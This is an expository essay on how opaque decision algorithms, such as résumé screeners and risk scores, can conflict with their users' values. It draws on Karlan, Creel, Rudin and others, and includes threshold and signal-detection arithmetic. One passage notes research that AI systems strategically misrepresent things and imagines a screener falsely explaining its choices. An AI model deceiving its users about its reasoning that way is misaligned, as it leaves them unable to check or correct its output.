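# Opacity in decision algorithms and whether users can notice value conflicts

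## How an algorithm can conflict with its user's values, and what noticing it requires

A decision algorithm is a computer procedure whose output a person uses to make a decision that remains her own. Employers use these algorithms to cut hundreds of job applications down to a shortlist, judges consult risk scores at bail and parole hearings, and doctors run patient files through diagnostic software before ordering tests. Most of these users know little about how the output is produced, a lack of knowledge that philosophers and computer scientists call opacity. Opacity is relative to a person, so a program may be opaque to the manager who bought it even if the engineer who built it understands it well.

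Writing on opacity has mostly dealt with the people subject to decisions, such as rejected applicants or defendants. But opacity also affects the person who uses an algorithm to decide. The algorithm may weigh factors in a way she would reject, and if she cannot see this, she will unknowingly act against her own commitments. A value conflict is a mismatch between the user's commitments and what the algorithm's output in effect favours.

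In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, the philosopher Brett Karlan gives the example of Hallie, a hiring manager at a large technology company. More than 250 people have applied for one entry-level job, and she can interview four to six of them. She wants a qualified candidate and is committed to treating every applicant fairly. She uses a résumé-screening algorithm that looks for markers of success in education and earlier employment, and it narrows the pool to fifteen. She interviews six and hires one, who does the job well.

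Karlan thinks Hallie has probably not kept her commitment to fairness. He points to audit studies in which identical résumés drew more callbacks under male, white-sounding names, a pattern that has persisted despite the spread of screening software. The screener may have kept an equally qualified applicant out of Hallie's pool only because it linked a feature of that applicant's résumé with poor performance.

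In a second version of the story, Hallie has doubts and tries to question the screener, but finds no way to do it. She contacts the vendor, which tells her that the screener's internal workings are a business secret. Pressed for time, she uses the shortlist anyway. In a third version, she has a human assistant instead of the screener. She notices that the assistant's picks share white-sounding names and degrees from elite private colleges, and asks why. The assistant explains that they want the "right kind of people". Hallie is appalled and throws the list out.

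The comparison changes two things at once, because with the assistant Hallie both reads through the picks to spot a pattern and asks about it. She could read the screener's fifteen résumés in the same way. But she cannot get an answer from the screener, and she gets one from the assistant only because the assistant is candid about a prejudice that many people would hide. Karlan grants that human advisers can lie, but argues that one can ask them for reasons and hold them to account, which he thinks is impossible with current algorithms. A screener built on a language model would by now answer Hallie in fluent prose, but the answer might not describe what produced the shortlist.

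### Authenticity and autonomy

Karlan calls Hallie's decision inauthentic. He takes the idea from the philosopher David Brink, who holds that a person acts authentically when she acts on ideals she reflectively and sincerely accepts at that moment. Acting prudently, by contrast, also requires her to consider the ideals she expects to hold later. Karlan restricts the idea of authenticity to areas where a person has explicit commitments. Otherwise, every choice of chocolate over vanilla ice cream would count as authentic just because the person has no principle about ice cream flavors that the choice could violate.

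Authenticity in this sense does not make a decision good. In a fourth version, Hallie cares only about competence, agrees with her prejudiced assistant and decides authentically, but Karlan sees nothing of value in that. Authenticity also does not depend on what she could have known. Karlan also describes a doctor, Dahlia, who has an incapacitated patient whose wishes nobody knows. She relies on a program, so far hypothetical, that predicts patients' preferences, and it indicates that this patient would want aggressive treatment. The patient recovers and tells Dahlia that she would have preferred not to have it. Dahlia may be blameless, but Karlan thinks it reasonable for her to regret that her action did not match her values. By the same reasoning, Hallie's shortlist can go against her commitment even if she never finds out.

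On his account, autonomy is separate from authenticity. An autonomous choice is free of coercion and expresses the chooser's rational agency. People often freely act against their own values, and a threat can force someone to do what she believes in anyway. Nobody coerced Hallie, so her autonomy may be intact even though her decision is inauthentic. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) instead treats authenticity and competence as the two main conditions of autonomy, so on its scheme a manager in Hallie's position loses some autonomy too. The disagreement is largely about how broadly to define autonomy, and the mismatch exists under either definition.

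A different argument from autonomy concerns the people the decisions affect. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines that every application for a government job goes through one algorithm, GOV-1, which is reliable, fair and open to appeal. Applicants still cannot tell whether an exchange programme would help them more than high grades, so they cannot plan their lives around the job they want. Vaassen's applicants need to know how to change the outcome, but Hallie needs to know whether she can endorse it. A tip that helps one applicant improve her chances may give Hallie no information about how the screener treats the other 250.

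### Where values enter an algorithm

Hallie's screener can conflict with her values even if nobody programs a prejudice into it, because the people who build and run it make value judgments at several points, often without thinking of them as such.

- The target variable is the measurable quantity that the model learns to predict. A vendor cannot measure "good employee" directly, so the model might predict whether a new hire stays for two years. Someone who leaves after eighteen months to look after a parent then counts as a failure.
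- The input features are the facts about each applicant that go into the model. A degree from an elite private college may predict success at work, and it also tracks the income of the applicant's parents.
- The training data are the past cases from which the model learns. If the company promoted few women, its records hold few examples of women succeeding there.
- The decision threshold is the predicted probability above which the system recommends an interview. If missing a good applicant is four times as bad as wasting an interview, the threshold should be 0.2. If the wasted interview is four times as bad, it should be 0.8. An applicant with an even chance of doing well gets through under the first rule and fails under the second, on the same prediction.
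- The ranking weights fix how much each consideration counts against the others. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula for ranking social media posts in which the predicted chance of a share counts ten times as much as the chance of a like, and the chance of a comment three times as much. A screener that gave an unbroken employment record three times the weight of relevant skills would rest on a judgement of the same sort.
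- The owner has aims of its own. A job board that sells promoted profiles has a reason to put paying applicants near the top.

An algorithm that learns from its user's behaviour can still conflict with her values. Social media platforms infer what people want from clicks and viewing time, but Brown objects that behaviour is a poor guide to the desires people endorse on reflection. Someone who spends twelve seconds on a video may have enjoyed it, thought it a waste of time, or turned away to listen to a spouse. Similarly, a screener trained on Hallie's past shortlists would reproduce her habits, including any bias in them that she deplores.

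### Conflicts and errors

A value conflict is different from a plain error. Dahlia's program rightly aimed to predict the patient's own wishes, but it got them wrong. Karlan counts Dahlia's decision as inauthentic, but Dahlia did not object to what the program's makers set out to predict.

The reverse happens to Georgia, a graduate student in another of Karlan's cases, who wants to read a representative range of views before choosing between philosophy and law school. She doesn't know that a group of law schools has paid Google's parent company to rank articles recommending law higher. Every article she reads may be accurate, but her search still fails her commitment to a representative range. Karlan adds a version in which the ranking happens to bring up the same articles without any payment, and he is reluctant to treat the two versions as equivalent. In the paid version, other people also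 wrong Georgia, but both versions conflict equally with her commitment because she reads the same pages in each.

Hallie's screener could both make inaccurate predictions and conflict with her values, for instance if it underrated women who would have done well. It could also predict two-year stays perfectly and still conflict with her values. The difference matters because errors tend to be noticeable. Hallie sees bad hires at work, but a good hire, like the one in Karlan's story, seems to confirm that the screener works, and she never meets the applicants who lost out unfairly.

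For the same reason, some proposed safeguards would miss value conflicts. Buijsman and colleagues observe that AI systems lack the failure signals of other tools, such as visible damage on a shovel or the indicator lights in a cockpit, and they suggest warning users when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Such warnings would help with errors, but a screener that marks down career breaks does so on ordinary résumés, which would not trigger them.

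### What noticing requires

Noticing a value conflict means coming to believe that it exists, on relevant grounds and in time to act. Hallie does this with the prejudiced assistant. She knows that she cares about fairness, and she has information that bears on it, first the names and colleges on the résumés and then the assistant's reply. She recognizes that this information bears on fairness before she has used the list.

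She could have failed at any of these points. A manager who has never asked herself what fair hiring requires might read the same list and see nothing wrong. Another might know that the screener learns from the company's past successes but think this sensible, because she does not know how hard it was for some groups to get in. Karlan makes a similar remark. If a report on the screener's bias arrives after the job offer, the manager can regret the decision but do little about it. A cynic who distrusts all software may be right that this screener is unfair, but she has not noticed its unfairness, because she would have thought the same of a fair one.

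Opacity mainly deprives users of information. The psychology paper *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) divides the detection of discrimination into two stages. The observer first applies a standard to work out what a just decision would have been. If the actual decision differs, the observer then asks whether the person's group membership or something else explains the gap. Hallie can't complete the first stage because, to work out who belonged on the shortlist, she would have to read the 235 or more résumés that the screener left out, and she bought the screener to avoid reading them.

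### Measuring sensitivity and readiness to object

The cynic is also a reason not to judge people by how many conflicts they catch. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the general readiness to say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard quantities. Suppose researchers show a manager many shortlists, some from screeners that conflict with her values and some from screeners that do not, and ask her each time whether there is a conflict. The hit rate H is the share of conflicting shortlists that she flags. The false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless ones that she flags. Her sensitivity d′ and her criterion c are then:

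d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means she cannot tell the two kinds of shortlist apart. A positive c means she leans towards "no conflict" and wants strong evidence before she objects, while a negative c means she objects easily.

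Suppose she flags half of the conflicting shortlists and 16 per cent of the harmless ones. Her d′ is 0 − (−1), or about 1.0, so she has some ability to tell them apart. Her c is −0.5 × (0 − 1), or about 0.5, so she is slow to object. Suppose a warning that résumé screeners are often biased then raises her hit rate to 84 per cent and her false alarm rate to 50 per cent. She catches more conflicts, but her d′ is still about 1.0. Only c has changed, to about −0.5, because she has become more suspicious of every screener, fair or unfair. A manager who tossed a coin over each shortlist would match her original hit rate with a d′ of zero. Anyone whose shortlists looked the same whether or not the screener conflicted with her values would also have a d′ of zero, however vigilant she was.

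The formulas assume that the strength of the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of case. If it doesn't, the measured sensitivity depends on the criterion. Yes-or-no answers alone are not enough to test this assumption.

Jakob and colleagues applied these measures to pay decisions. Their participants first practised a rule, under which an employee deserves a rise if the average of three scores is above 3.5, until they had predicted 18 out of 20 decisions correctly. They then reviewed 256 decisions by a company panel, now with each employee's name and portrait, and flagged the ones they suspected of bias. In the first three of the five studies, the harm a decision did had a large effect on the criterion but only a small one on sensitivity. Familiar expectations about who suffers discrimination also affected the criterion. Training people to spot cues makes sense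 where sensitivity is low, whereas a skewed criterion calls for correcting their beliefs about how common discrimination is. The panel in these studies was human, and the participants, unlike Hallie, knew a clear rule and could see every relevant score.

Hallie may not even have a settled standard of fairness. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), which proposes signal detection as a way to study people overseeing AI, points out that a standard of fairness must be chosen before unfairness can be detected. For value conflicts, that standard has to be the user's own. Which shortlists conflict with Hallie's values, and therefore her hit rate, depends on whether she means that identical résumés should get identical treatment or that men and women should get through at equal rates.

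The right value for the criterion depends on the consequences of the mistakes. Benk (2026) uses the same two measures for analysts who decide with AI assistance whether to confirm a suspect, where a readiness to say yes leads to false accusations. If Hallie raises a false alarm about a résumé screener, she loses a usable tool and spends some long evenings reading.

### Does opacity make conflicts more likely?

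Karlan names four conditions under which inauthentic decisions are likely to arise. First, the decision is complex. Second, the algorithm gives a moderate degree of aid, so the user relies on it but still makes the decision herself, unlike in high-speed trading, where software acts before any person could. Third, the algorithm is fairly opaque, whether because it outputs only a recommendation, its computation is too large to follow, or its owner keeps it secret. Fourth, the user knows little about such technology or the social setting in which it operates.

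On opacity he makes a stronger claim: the more opaque the algorithm, the more likely it is that a disconnect will arise between the user's values and the way the algorithm operates. Taken literally, this does not follow. Opacity is a gap in Hallie's knowledge. If the vendor opened its files to her tomorrow, the screener would produce the same fifteen names and conflict with her commitment exactly as much as before. What would change is her chance of finding out. The probability that she acts on a conflict is a product of two factors:

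P(she acts on a conflict) = P(there is a conflict) × P(she goes ahead, given a conflict)

Suppose that 30 of every 100 screeners on the market conflict with her idea of fairness. If she notices half of those and drops them, she acts on the other 15. If opacity means she notices only 10 per cent of them, she acts on 27, even though the number that conflict is still 30.

Karlan probably has the second factor in mind, since he adds that Hallie could adjust her decision if she knew how such screeners function. His conclusion about decisions still holds after the correction. Opacity might also raise the first factor, though more slowly. A vendor has little reason to remove a bias that no customer can see, and the law schools would have wasted their money if Georgia had known about the bias. But these are claims about how sellers behave over time, and supporting them would take evidence from actual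 markets, which Karlan's invented cases cannot supply.

Making the screener less opaque helps Hallie only if she then acts, and in the second version of her story she already has doubts but goes ahead because she is short of time. On Karlan's own account, her decision can be authentic even with an opaque screener, if the screener matches her idea of fairness by luck.

### Unclear and shifting values

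All this assumes that Hallie's commitment is clear to her and doesn't change. Karlan concedes that much of what people value is implicit, or a mixture they could not spell out. An algorithm might then fit a user's implicit values better than her stated principles suggest. He also raises the more worrying possibility that heavy reliance on the screener could erode Hallie's values until all she can say about hiring is that she uses it.

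Published responses have taken up both points. Brown also starts from the idea that authenticity involves acting on desires one endorses, but adds self-understanding as a second dimension and argues that algorithms sometimes help with it. In Brown's example, Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage, sees so much LGBTQ+ content in his social media feed that he begins to think afresh about his bisexuality. He may, however, be misreading the feed, since the platform could be choosing the content because of his neighbourhood. Hallie might likewise learn from her unease at a shortlist that she means more by fairness than she had realised, but she may draw the wrong lesson if she cannot tell why the algorithm chose those fifteen names.

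Buijsman and colleagues object that Karlan's account is static, because it compares a decision with the values a person holds at the time and does not ask how she came to hold them. They argue that AI support can change people's values without their awareness, and that people cannot judge whether a change fits who they are if they cannot become aware of it. They cite an experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system went on making more errors after the researchers took the system away. In another, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about social media with a slanted writing assistant and afterwards leaned towards the opinion it favoured, and most of them did not realise that it was slanted. Neither experiment shows people abandoning a commitment like Hallie's, since the first concerns a habit of classification, the second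 concerns an opinion on a single topic, and both tested people soon after they had used the system. Buijsman and colleagues themselves only postulate the longer-term change in values.

If it does happen, it would be very hard to notice, because it removes the conflict. Suppose years of using the screener lead Hallie to believe that a career break really should count against an applicant. Her decisions then match her values again and count as authentic under Brink's test, so she has no mismatch to notice.

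## The kinds of opacity and what each one hides

Karlan's three sources of opacity are recommendation-only output, computational opacity and trade-secret opacity. They differ in what it would take to remove them. A vendor could improve a bare recommendation by showing probabilities, alternatives or reasons, and it could reveal a trade secret by publishing a file, but neither step would make a large network readable.

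Other writers have classified opacity differently. Their categories do not correspond to one another because some writers group opacity by its cause, some by who lacks the knowledge, and some by what that person does not know.

### Opacity to whom

Many writers start from a definition of opacity as relative to a person, which the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person if she does not know, at a given time, all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on what she is trying to find out. It is essentially opaque to her if a being of her kind could not know them all.

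Greif points out in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people differ in their interests as well as their knowledge, and that often no common standard settles which elements are relevant. An engineer who wants the screener to run faster needs to know how it uses memory, while Hallie needs to know how it treats a career break. The engineer might understand everything that matters to her own job and still be unable to tell Hallie. Greif reads even essential opacity as relative to the knower, meaning that a particular kind of knower has no realistic way past its limits. Humphreys considered whether some computer-based science might be closed to humans but open to AI systems.

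Taken strictly, the definition makes almost everything opaque to almost everyone. Hallie does not know every relevant fact about how her human assistant thinks either. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, suggests the more practical standard that people who use an AI system should be able to explain the decisions they based on it. He traces the worry about opacity to the practice of justifying decisions. A customer who asks why the bank refused her a credit card wants reasons, and a list of causes may not supply them. Hallie could meet Müller's standard without knowing every number in the screener, as long as she knew enough to defend the shortlist.

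Müller then distinguishes three depths of opacity. Opacity is shallow when the people affected do not know how a system reached its output, but the institution running it could find out. It is standard, or "black box", opacity when the experts do not know either, as often happens with machine learning. It is deep when even the best experts could not know. His example is the information hidden in a large dataset, since nobody can say what future methods might extract from it or what it might reveal when combined with other data. If Hallie had promised applicants that their résumés would never reveal a pregnancy or a religion, no expert could assure her she was keeping the promise.

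Hallie doesn't fit well into the shallow category. Müller separates an institution from the people it judges, and he says that the people who lack knowledge of the system have no control over its output and so no responsibility for it. Hallie belongs to the institution and is responsible for whom she interviews, yet she knows no more about the screener than the applicants do. The vendor, a third party, is the one that could find out how it works.

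### What causes it

The sociologist Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* sorts opacity by three causes: secrecy by companies and states, technical illiteracy, and the scale and character of machine learning, whose mathematics does not match the way people reason. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and treats her third cause as a variant of Humphreys' idea.

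Two of Burrell's causes match trade-secret and computational opacity. Another, technical illiteracy, matches Karlan's separate condition that the user knows little about the technology. A recommendation-only output has no obvious place on Burrell's list, since a vendor with no secrets can still build a screen that shows only names. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) has a category that fits it, "accidental" opacity, which covers poor interfaces, missing documentation and institutional secrecy. The paper contrasts this with opacity intrinsic to a complex model, and argues that institutions should reduce the accidental kind and learn to manage the intrinsic kind. "Accidental" is a poor label for deliberate secrecy, but the category groups things a vendor could change without building a new model.

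The boundary between illiteracy and scale is also less sharp than Burrell's list suggests. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, observe that even someone fully competent to understand a model may fail to do so because it has too many connections for anyone to go through. Developers may also retrain a system within weeks or months, before reviewers have finished examining the old version. Wood and Rebera call such systems opaque in practice, and reserve "opaque in principle" for systems that no human is in a position to understand, for example because the system rewrote its own program while running.

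The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants models that people can read to replace black boxes in important decisions. Her *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) lists only two kinds of black box, models that are too complicated for a human to comprehend and models that are proprietary, and adds that some models are both. If a complicated model is public, people at least know which variables it uses and what form it takes, so they can try to analyse its parts. They may not even be able to feed test cases to a proprietary model, however simple it is. Rudin also argues that a company has a reason to make a secret formula complicated, because outsiders could work out a very simple one from its outputs.

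Newer lists add more causes of opacity. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on how governments oversee AI, includes an adversarial kind and links it to evidence that AI systems strategically misrepresent things. If a screener gave Hallie a false account of how it chose the fifteen names, it would be opaque to her even if everyone at the vendor was honest.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

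In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel treats opacity as a lack of knowledge about a program and distinguishes three levels of that knowledge. A person could know the algorithm, which is an abstract procedure; the code, which can be written in many ways for the same algorithm; or how the code runs on a particular machine with particular data.

Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program follows, meaning the high-level rules that turn its input into output. Creel's example of a case where this knowledge is missing is a climate model, which scientists build over many years from smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make these work together, they add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical basis. The model may still appear to follow a tidy algorithm, but the kludges can change what it computes.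 Similarly, a résumé screener that its vendor patches after each customer complaint could gradually stop working as its brochure describes.

Machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the system learns. If Hallie's vendor told her that it used a neural network trained on past hires, she would know how the screener learned but not what rules it ended up with.

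Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Cosmologists knew what the packages were meant to calculate, but comparing the results revealed coding errors they had not known about. Creel gives a smaller example from the programming language Python, whose built-in integration functions accept many types of data but may not treat them all as expected. The functions return a number without warning, so the programmer may never suspect that they calculated something other than what she intended.

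A structural fault can produce a value conflict as well as a wrong number. Suppose the vendor shares Hallie's view of career breaks and designs the screener to ignore them, but the code records each month without a job as a zero and averages experience over all months. An applicant with six years of work and two years at home would get three quarters of the credit she is due. The vendor could then mislead Hallie while describing its algorithm in good faith.

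Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel describes balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip individual bits from 0 to 1 or back, which can't be seen in the algorithm or the code. The teams therefore use circuits that resist such flips and repair the ones that occur.

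A random bit flip makes a result wrong but favours no one, so it is a poor model of a value conflict. But input data can be wrong in a consistent direction. For example, a screening program might fail to read résumés in a layout common in one country and pass those applicants on with blank job histories. This can happen even if the code never mentions nationality, and Hallie would learn of the problem only by looking at the data the program received on the day she used it.

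### Why one kind does not guarantee another

Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, contrary to philosophers who hoped that one would lead to another. Humphreys suggested that a model becomes transparent when people can break it into modular steps, each acceptable on its own and in combination with the rest. Creel replies that breaking a program into steps is easy, since most code is already divided into named functions. A reader could check each function and still not see how they interact or how much each contributes to the result, and checking all the functions in a long program might take more than a lifetime.

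Following a single case through the program is not enough either. Creel points out that the one path people can trace might lead straight to an error message. If the vendor walked Hallie through one résumé's rejection, she would learn how the screener handled that résumé but could not infer how it treats career breaks in general.

Creel also criticizes Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg's proposal that people understand a climate model when they can tell how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures. Her counterexample is a political science model in which a strong economy predicts that the governing party will win re-election. Researchers can attribute the model's success to that one component without knowing why the economy has this effect. This example concerns gaps in knowledge about voters more than about a program, so it supports her claim less directly than the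 cosmology software does. In the cosmology case, scientists knew what the code was meant to calculate but didn't know that it got the calculation wrong.

Creel's taxonomy covers only the opacity that troubles skilled and knowledgeable people. It excludes cases in which a company or government conceals information and cases in which users cannot understand the information they receive, and this limit matters for Hallie. Karlan cites Creel for the distinctions among opacities just before he lists bare recommendations, unreadable computation and commercial secrecy, but her three kinds do not include trade secrets. For secrecy he relies on Rudin. Creel's scheme is still useful as a list of what a secret can conceal, because a vendor that refuses all questions withholds the algorithm, the code and the data together.

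### What arrest records leave out

One of Creel's examples involves a value conflict in the risk scores that some US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many of these scores rely on the number of earlier arrests, so if police are more likely to arrest members of one racial group for the same crimes, the scores carry that difference into bail and sentencing.

Suppose two men have each committed the same four offences. One lives where police make an arrest for half of such offences, and the other where they make one for a quarter, so the first man has two arrests on his record and the second has one. A simple score adds a point for each arrest, so the first man appears to be the greater risk. A judge who wants to treat like conduct alike would object to this, but she would find nothing wrong if she inspected the algorithm. Counting past arrests sounds sensible, the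 code adds correctly, and the arrest records are accurate. To see the problem, she would need to know about the five offences that led to no arrest, which the system has no record of.

Testing the score might not help her either. If the test counts someone as a reoffender only when police arrest him again, the same policing shapes the test results, and the score could appear highly accurate.

Creel concludes that people can detect the skew only if they know how the data were collected, how they are distributed and how the software uses them. She classifies this as a matter of run transparency, which is a little awkward because the policing would distort every run, not just one. The example also shows a limit of disclosure, since even if a company published its algorithm, code and entire dataset, the judge would still need to know something about the policing behind the data.

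### How the sources combine

Recommendation-only output, computational opacity and trade secrecy can each occur without the others. Rudin thinks that COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a fairly simple model that is kept secret. Conversely, a developer can publish every parameter of a large neural network, and people still won't be able to follow its computation.

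Even a simple, public model can reach its user as a bare recommendation. A screener might give one point for each year of relevant experience, subtract two for a career break, and list everyone with at least six points. An applicant with seven years' experience and a break scores five and is left off the list. Hallie could check this on paper in a minute. But if the software shows her only the names of those who passed, and nobody tells her that the rule is available, she will understand the result no better than if a neural network had made the list.

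An algorithm can be opaque for several reasons at once, so removing one may change little for the user. If the vendor published a network with billions of parameters, Hallie would still be unable to interpret it. If it added probabilities to the shortlist, she might see that an applicant missed a cut-off of 0.50 by two points, but she would not know whether his career break explained the gap.

### Which knowledge would expose which conflict

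The table lists the points where values enter an algorithm and what Hallie would need to know about each. The middle column uses Creel's terms where they apply.

| Where values enter | Knowledge that would expose a conflict | Source of opacity that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | Functional: what the model learned to predict, such as a two-year stay | Trade secrecy, or a recommendation-only output that does not name the target |
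| Input features | Functional: which facts about an applicant affect the result | Trade secrecy; computational opacity where a network forms its own features from raw text |
| Training data | Run, in Creel's broad sense: who collected the records, how, and whom they leave out | Trade secrecy for the records themselves; often a lack of documentation for their history |
| Decision threshold | Functional: the cut-off, together with each applicant's predicted probability | Recommendation-only output; trade secrecy |
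| Ranking weights | Functional: how much each consideration counts. Structural: whether the code applies those weights as intended | Trade secrecy for a short formula; computational opacity for a large network |
| Owner's aims | Who pays the owner and for what, which none of Creel's kinds covers | Trade secrecy |

Trade secrecy appears in every row and computational opacity in only two. Much of what Hallie needs to know is a decision that somebody at the vendor made and could state in a sentence, for example that the model predicts two-year stays. But the two rows with computational opacity cover features and weights, which determine most of what happens between a résumé and a shortlist. If the model is a large network, there may be nobody at the vendor who can explain them.

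Greif reports a distinction by the philosopher Florian Boge between not seeing how a model operates and not seeing what it represents. A user who understands how a model operates may still not know what its target variable means. Suppose the screener showed Hallie a "commitment score" for each applicant, along with every step of the arithmetic. She would know how the score was calculated, but unless someone told her that "commitment" meant staying for two years, she would not know what it measured and might take it for enthusiasm.

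In the last row, the code may show an effect but not the reason for it. An engineer reading the ranking program in Georgia's case could find that it gives extra weight to articles recommending law school, which would show that the results were not a representative sample. But the engineer would have to see the contract to learn that law schools had paid for the extra weight.

### When opacity matters

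Few people would want to know all this about every program they use. In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, Sullivan (2022) argues that how much opacity matters depends partly on moral and practical values. She starts from the claim that link uncertainty, meaning weak evidence that a model's patterns correspond to what it is supposed to represent, is usually a bigger obstacle to learning from the model than its inner workings are.

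Sullivan illustrates this with a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions. Researchers then trained a readable model on the same data and found that it rated patients with asthma as very low risk. Those patients had survived because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not put it into practice. They did not need to read the network to learn how hospitals treated these patients, but they did need the readable model to know to ask. Sullivan argues that somebody must decide how much evidence of this sort is enough, which is a value judgment because it depends on how bad it would be to send the wrong patient home.

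The setting also affects what counts as an adequate explanation. Sullivan compares COMPAS with HRisk+, an invented program that estimates cancer risk, and supposes that both are secret and use postcodes. Living in one postcode raises the risk of arrest because of how police work there, and the risk of cancer because the area is a former toxic waste site. A doctor can reasonably tell a patient that she needs extra screening because of where she lives. A judge who refused parole on the same ground might be citing a true statistic, but the prisoner could object that the decision should depend on what he himself would do. The judge therefore needs to know more than the doctor about how the score arises. Sullivan describes COMPAS as based on machine learning, whereas Rudin says that experts designed it by hand, and outsiders will have trouble settling which description is right as long as the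 formula is secret.

Sullivan measures understanding by how many questions a person can answer about what would have happened if things had been different, and she argues that the number required also depends on personal stakes. For example, Zoe and Thijs both look for flats on a platform that recommends listings chosen by "users like you". Zoe needs a flat soon and knows that such systems sometimes filter by race or nationality. Thijs has at least six months to find one, has never heard of the problem, and does not belong to a group it usually affects. Sullivan argues that Zoe must therefore be able to answer more of these questions than Thijs before she counts as understanding her recommendations.

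One could object that the two understand the platform equally well and that Zoe only has more reason to find out more, but she needs the extra answers to notice value conflicts either way. A more serious problem is that the example combines urgency, awareness of bias and the risk of suffering from it. If Thijs is committed to equal treatment, a platform that filters by nationality also conflicts with his values, and his ignorance makes him less likely to notice.

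Hallie resembles Thijs in that an unfair screener harms the rejected applicants rather than her. She needs to know about any unfairness because she is committed to the applicants and because jobs are important in people's lives. She might ask a vendor what-if questions like Sullivan's, such as whether an applicant would have made the list without the career break or with a degree from a different college. The version of Hallie who cares only about competence would find those answers less useful and would want to know whether the screener had passed over anyone who could have done the job better.

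## Outputs that give only a recommendation

A shortlist of fifteen job applicants combines a prediction of how likely each applicant is to do the job well with a value judgement about how high that chance must be to justify a recruiter's time. Weather forecasters usually give just the prediction, such as a 30 per cent chance of rain, and listeners decide for themselves whether to carry an umbrella. If a forecaster said only "no umbrella today", a listener who hates getting wet could not tell whether the chance of rain was 3 per cent or 30.

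### The threshold rule

Suppose the screener decides which files Hallie reads, and let p be the probability that an applicant would do the job well. Hallie can make two mistakes. She can read the file of someone who would do badly, which is a false positive and costs her C_FP. Or she can turn away someone who would have done well, which is a false negative and costs C_FN. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

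expected cost of reading the file = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of rejecting = p × C_FN

She should read the file when the first cost is smaller than the second. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so she should read it when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so Hallie does not have to put a number on each mistake. If she thinks they are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If she thinks losing a good applicant is four times as bad as reading a poor file, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), the 0.2 given earlier.

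For decades, doctors have weighed the harm of each possible mistake when deciding how likely a disease must be before they act. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds, one for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out how to set the threshold in machine learning and pointed out that standard learning algorithms, which aim for the highest accuracy, implicitly use 0.5. A vendor who has never thought about the harm mistakes do may therefore sell a screener that treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

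The right threshold can also vary from case to case even when a person's values stay the same. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2 per cent if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 4 per cent, but a $50 payment only if the chance is above about 23 per cent.

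### Seventy applicants in the middle

Suppose that 250 people apply, that the screener uses 0.5, and that Hallie's own view of the costs implies 0.2.

| Predicted chance of doing well | Applicants | Screener's rule (0.5) | Hallie's rule (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 30 | Read | Read |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | 70 | Reject | Read |
| Below 0.2 | 150 | Reject | Reject |

The screener rejects 70 people whose files Hallie would read, and they get the same "reject" as the 150 she would also turn down. If the average probability among the 70 is 0.3, about 21 of them would do the job well. Hallie counts a wasted reading as 1 and a lost good applicant as 4, so for her the errors total 84 if the whole group is rejected and 49 if all 70 files are read. For someone who thinks the two mistakes equally bad, rejecting the group totals only 21, while reading the files still totals 49. Each of them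 is right by their own values, and they agree on every prediction, so a test of the screener's accuracy would not settle the matter.

The direction of the disagreement affects whether she notices it. If the screener's threshold were lower than hers, weak files would pile up on her desk and she could complain. Because its threshold is higher, she never sees the applicants she would have passed but it rejected. Her only clue is that just 12 per cent of applicants got through, which could equally mean that the field was weak.

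### Thresholds in medical software

Wrong thresholds are easier to study in medicine, where researchers often publish a model's predictions and its errors. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) use ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, which is 95 per cent if doctors miss a cancer, 15 per cent if they catch it, and 5 per cent if they intervene unnecessarily on a benign tumour. Catching a cancer therefore reduces harm by 80 percentage points, and the risk threshold for intervening is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6 per cent.

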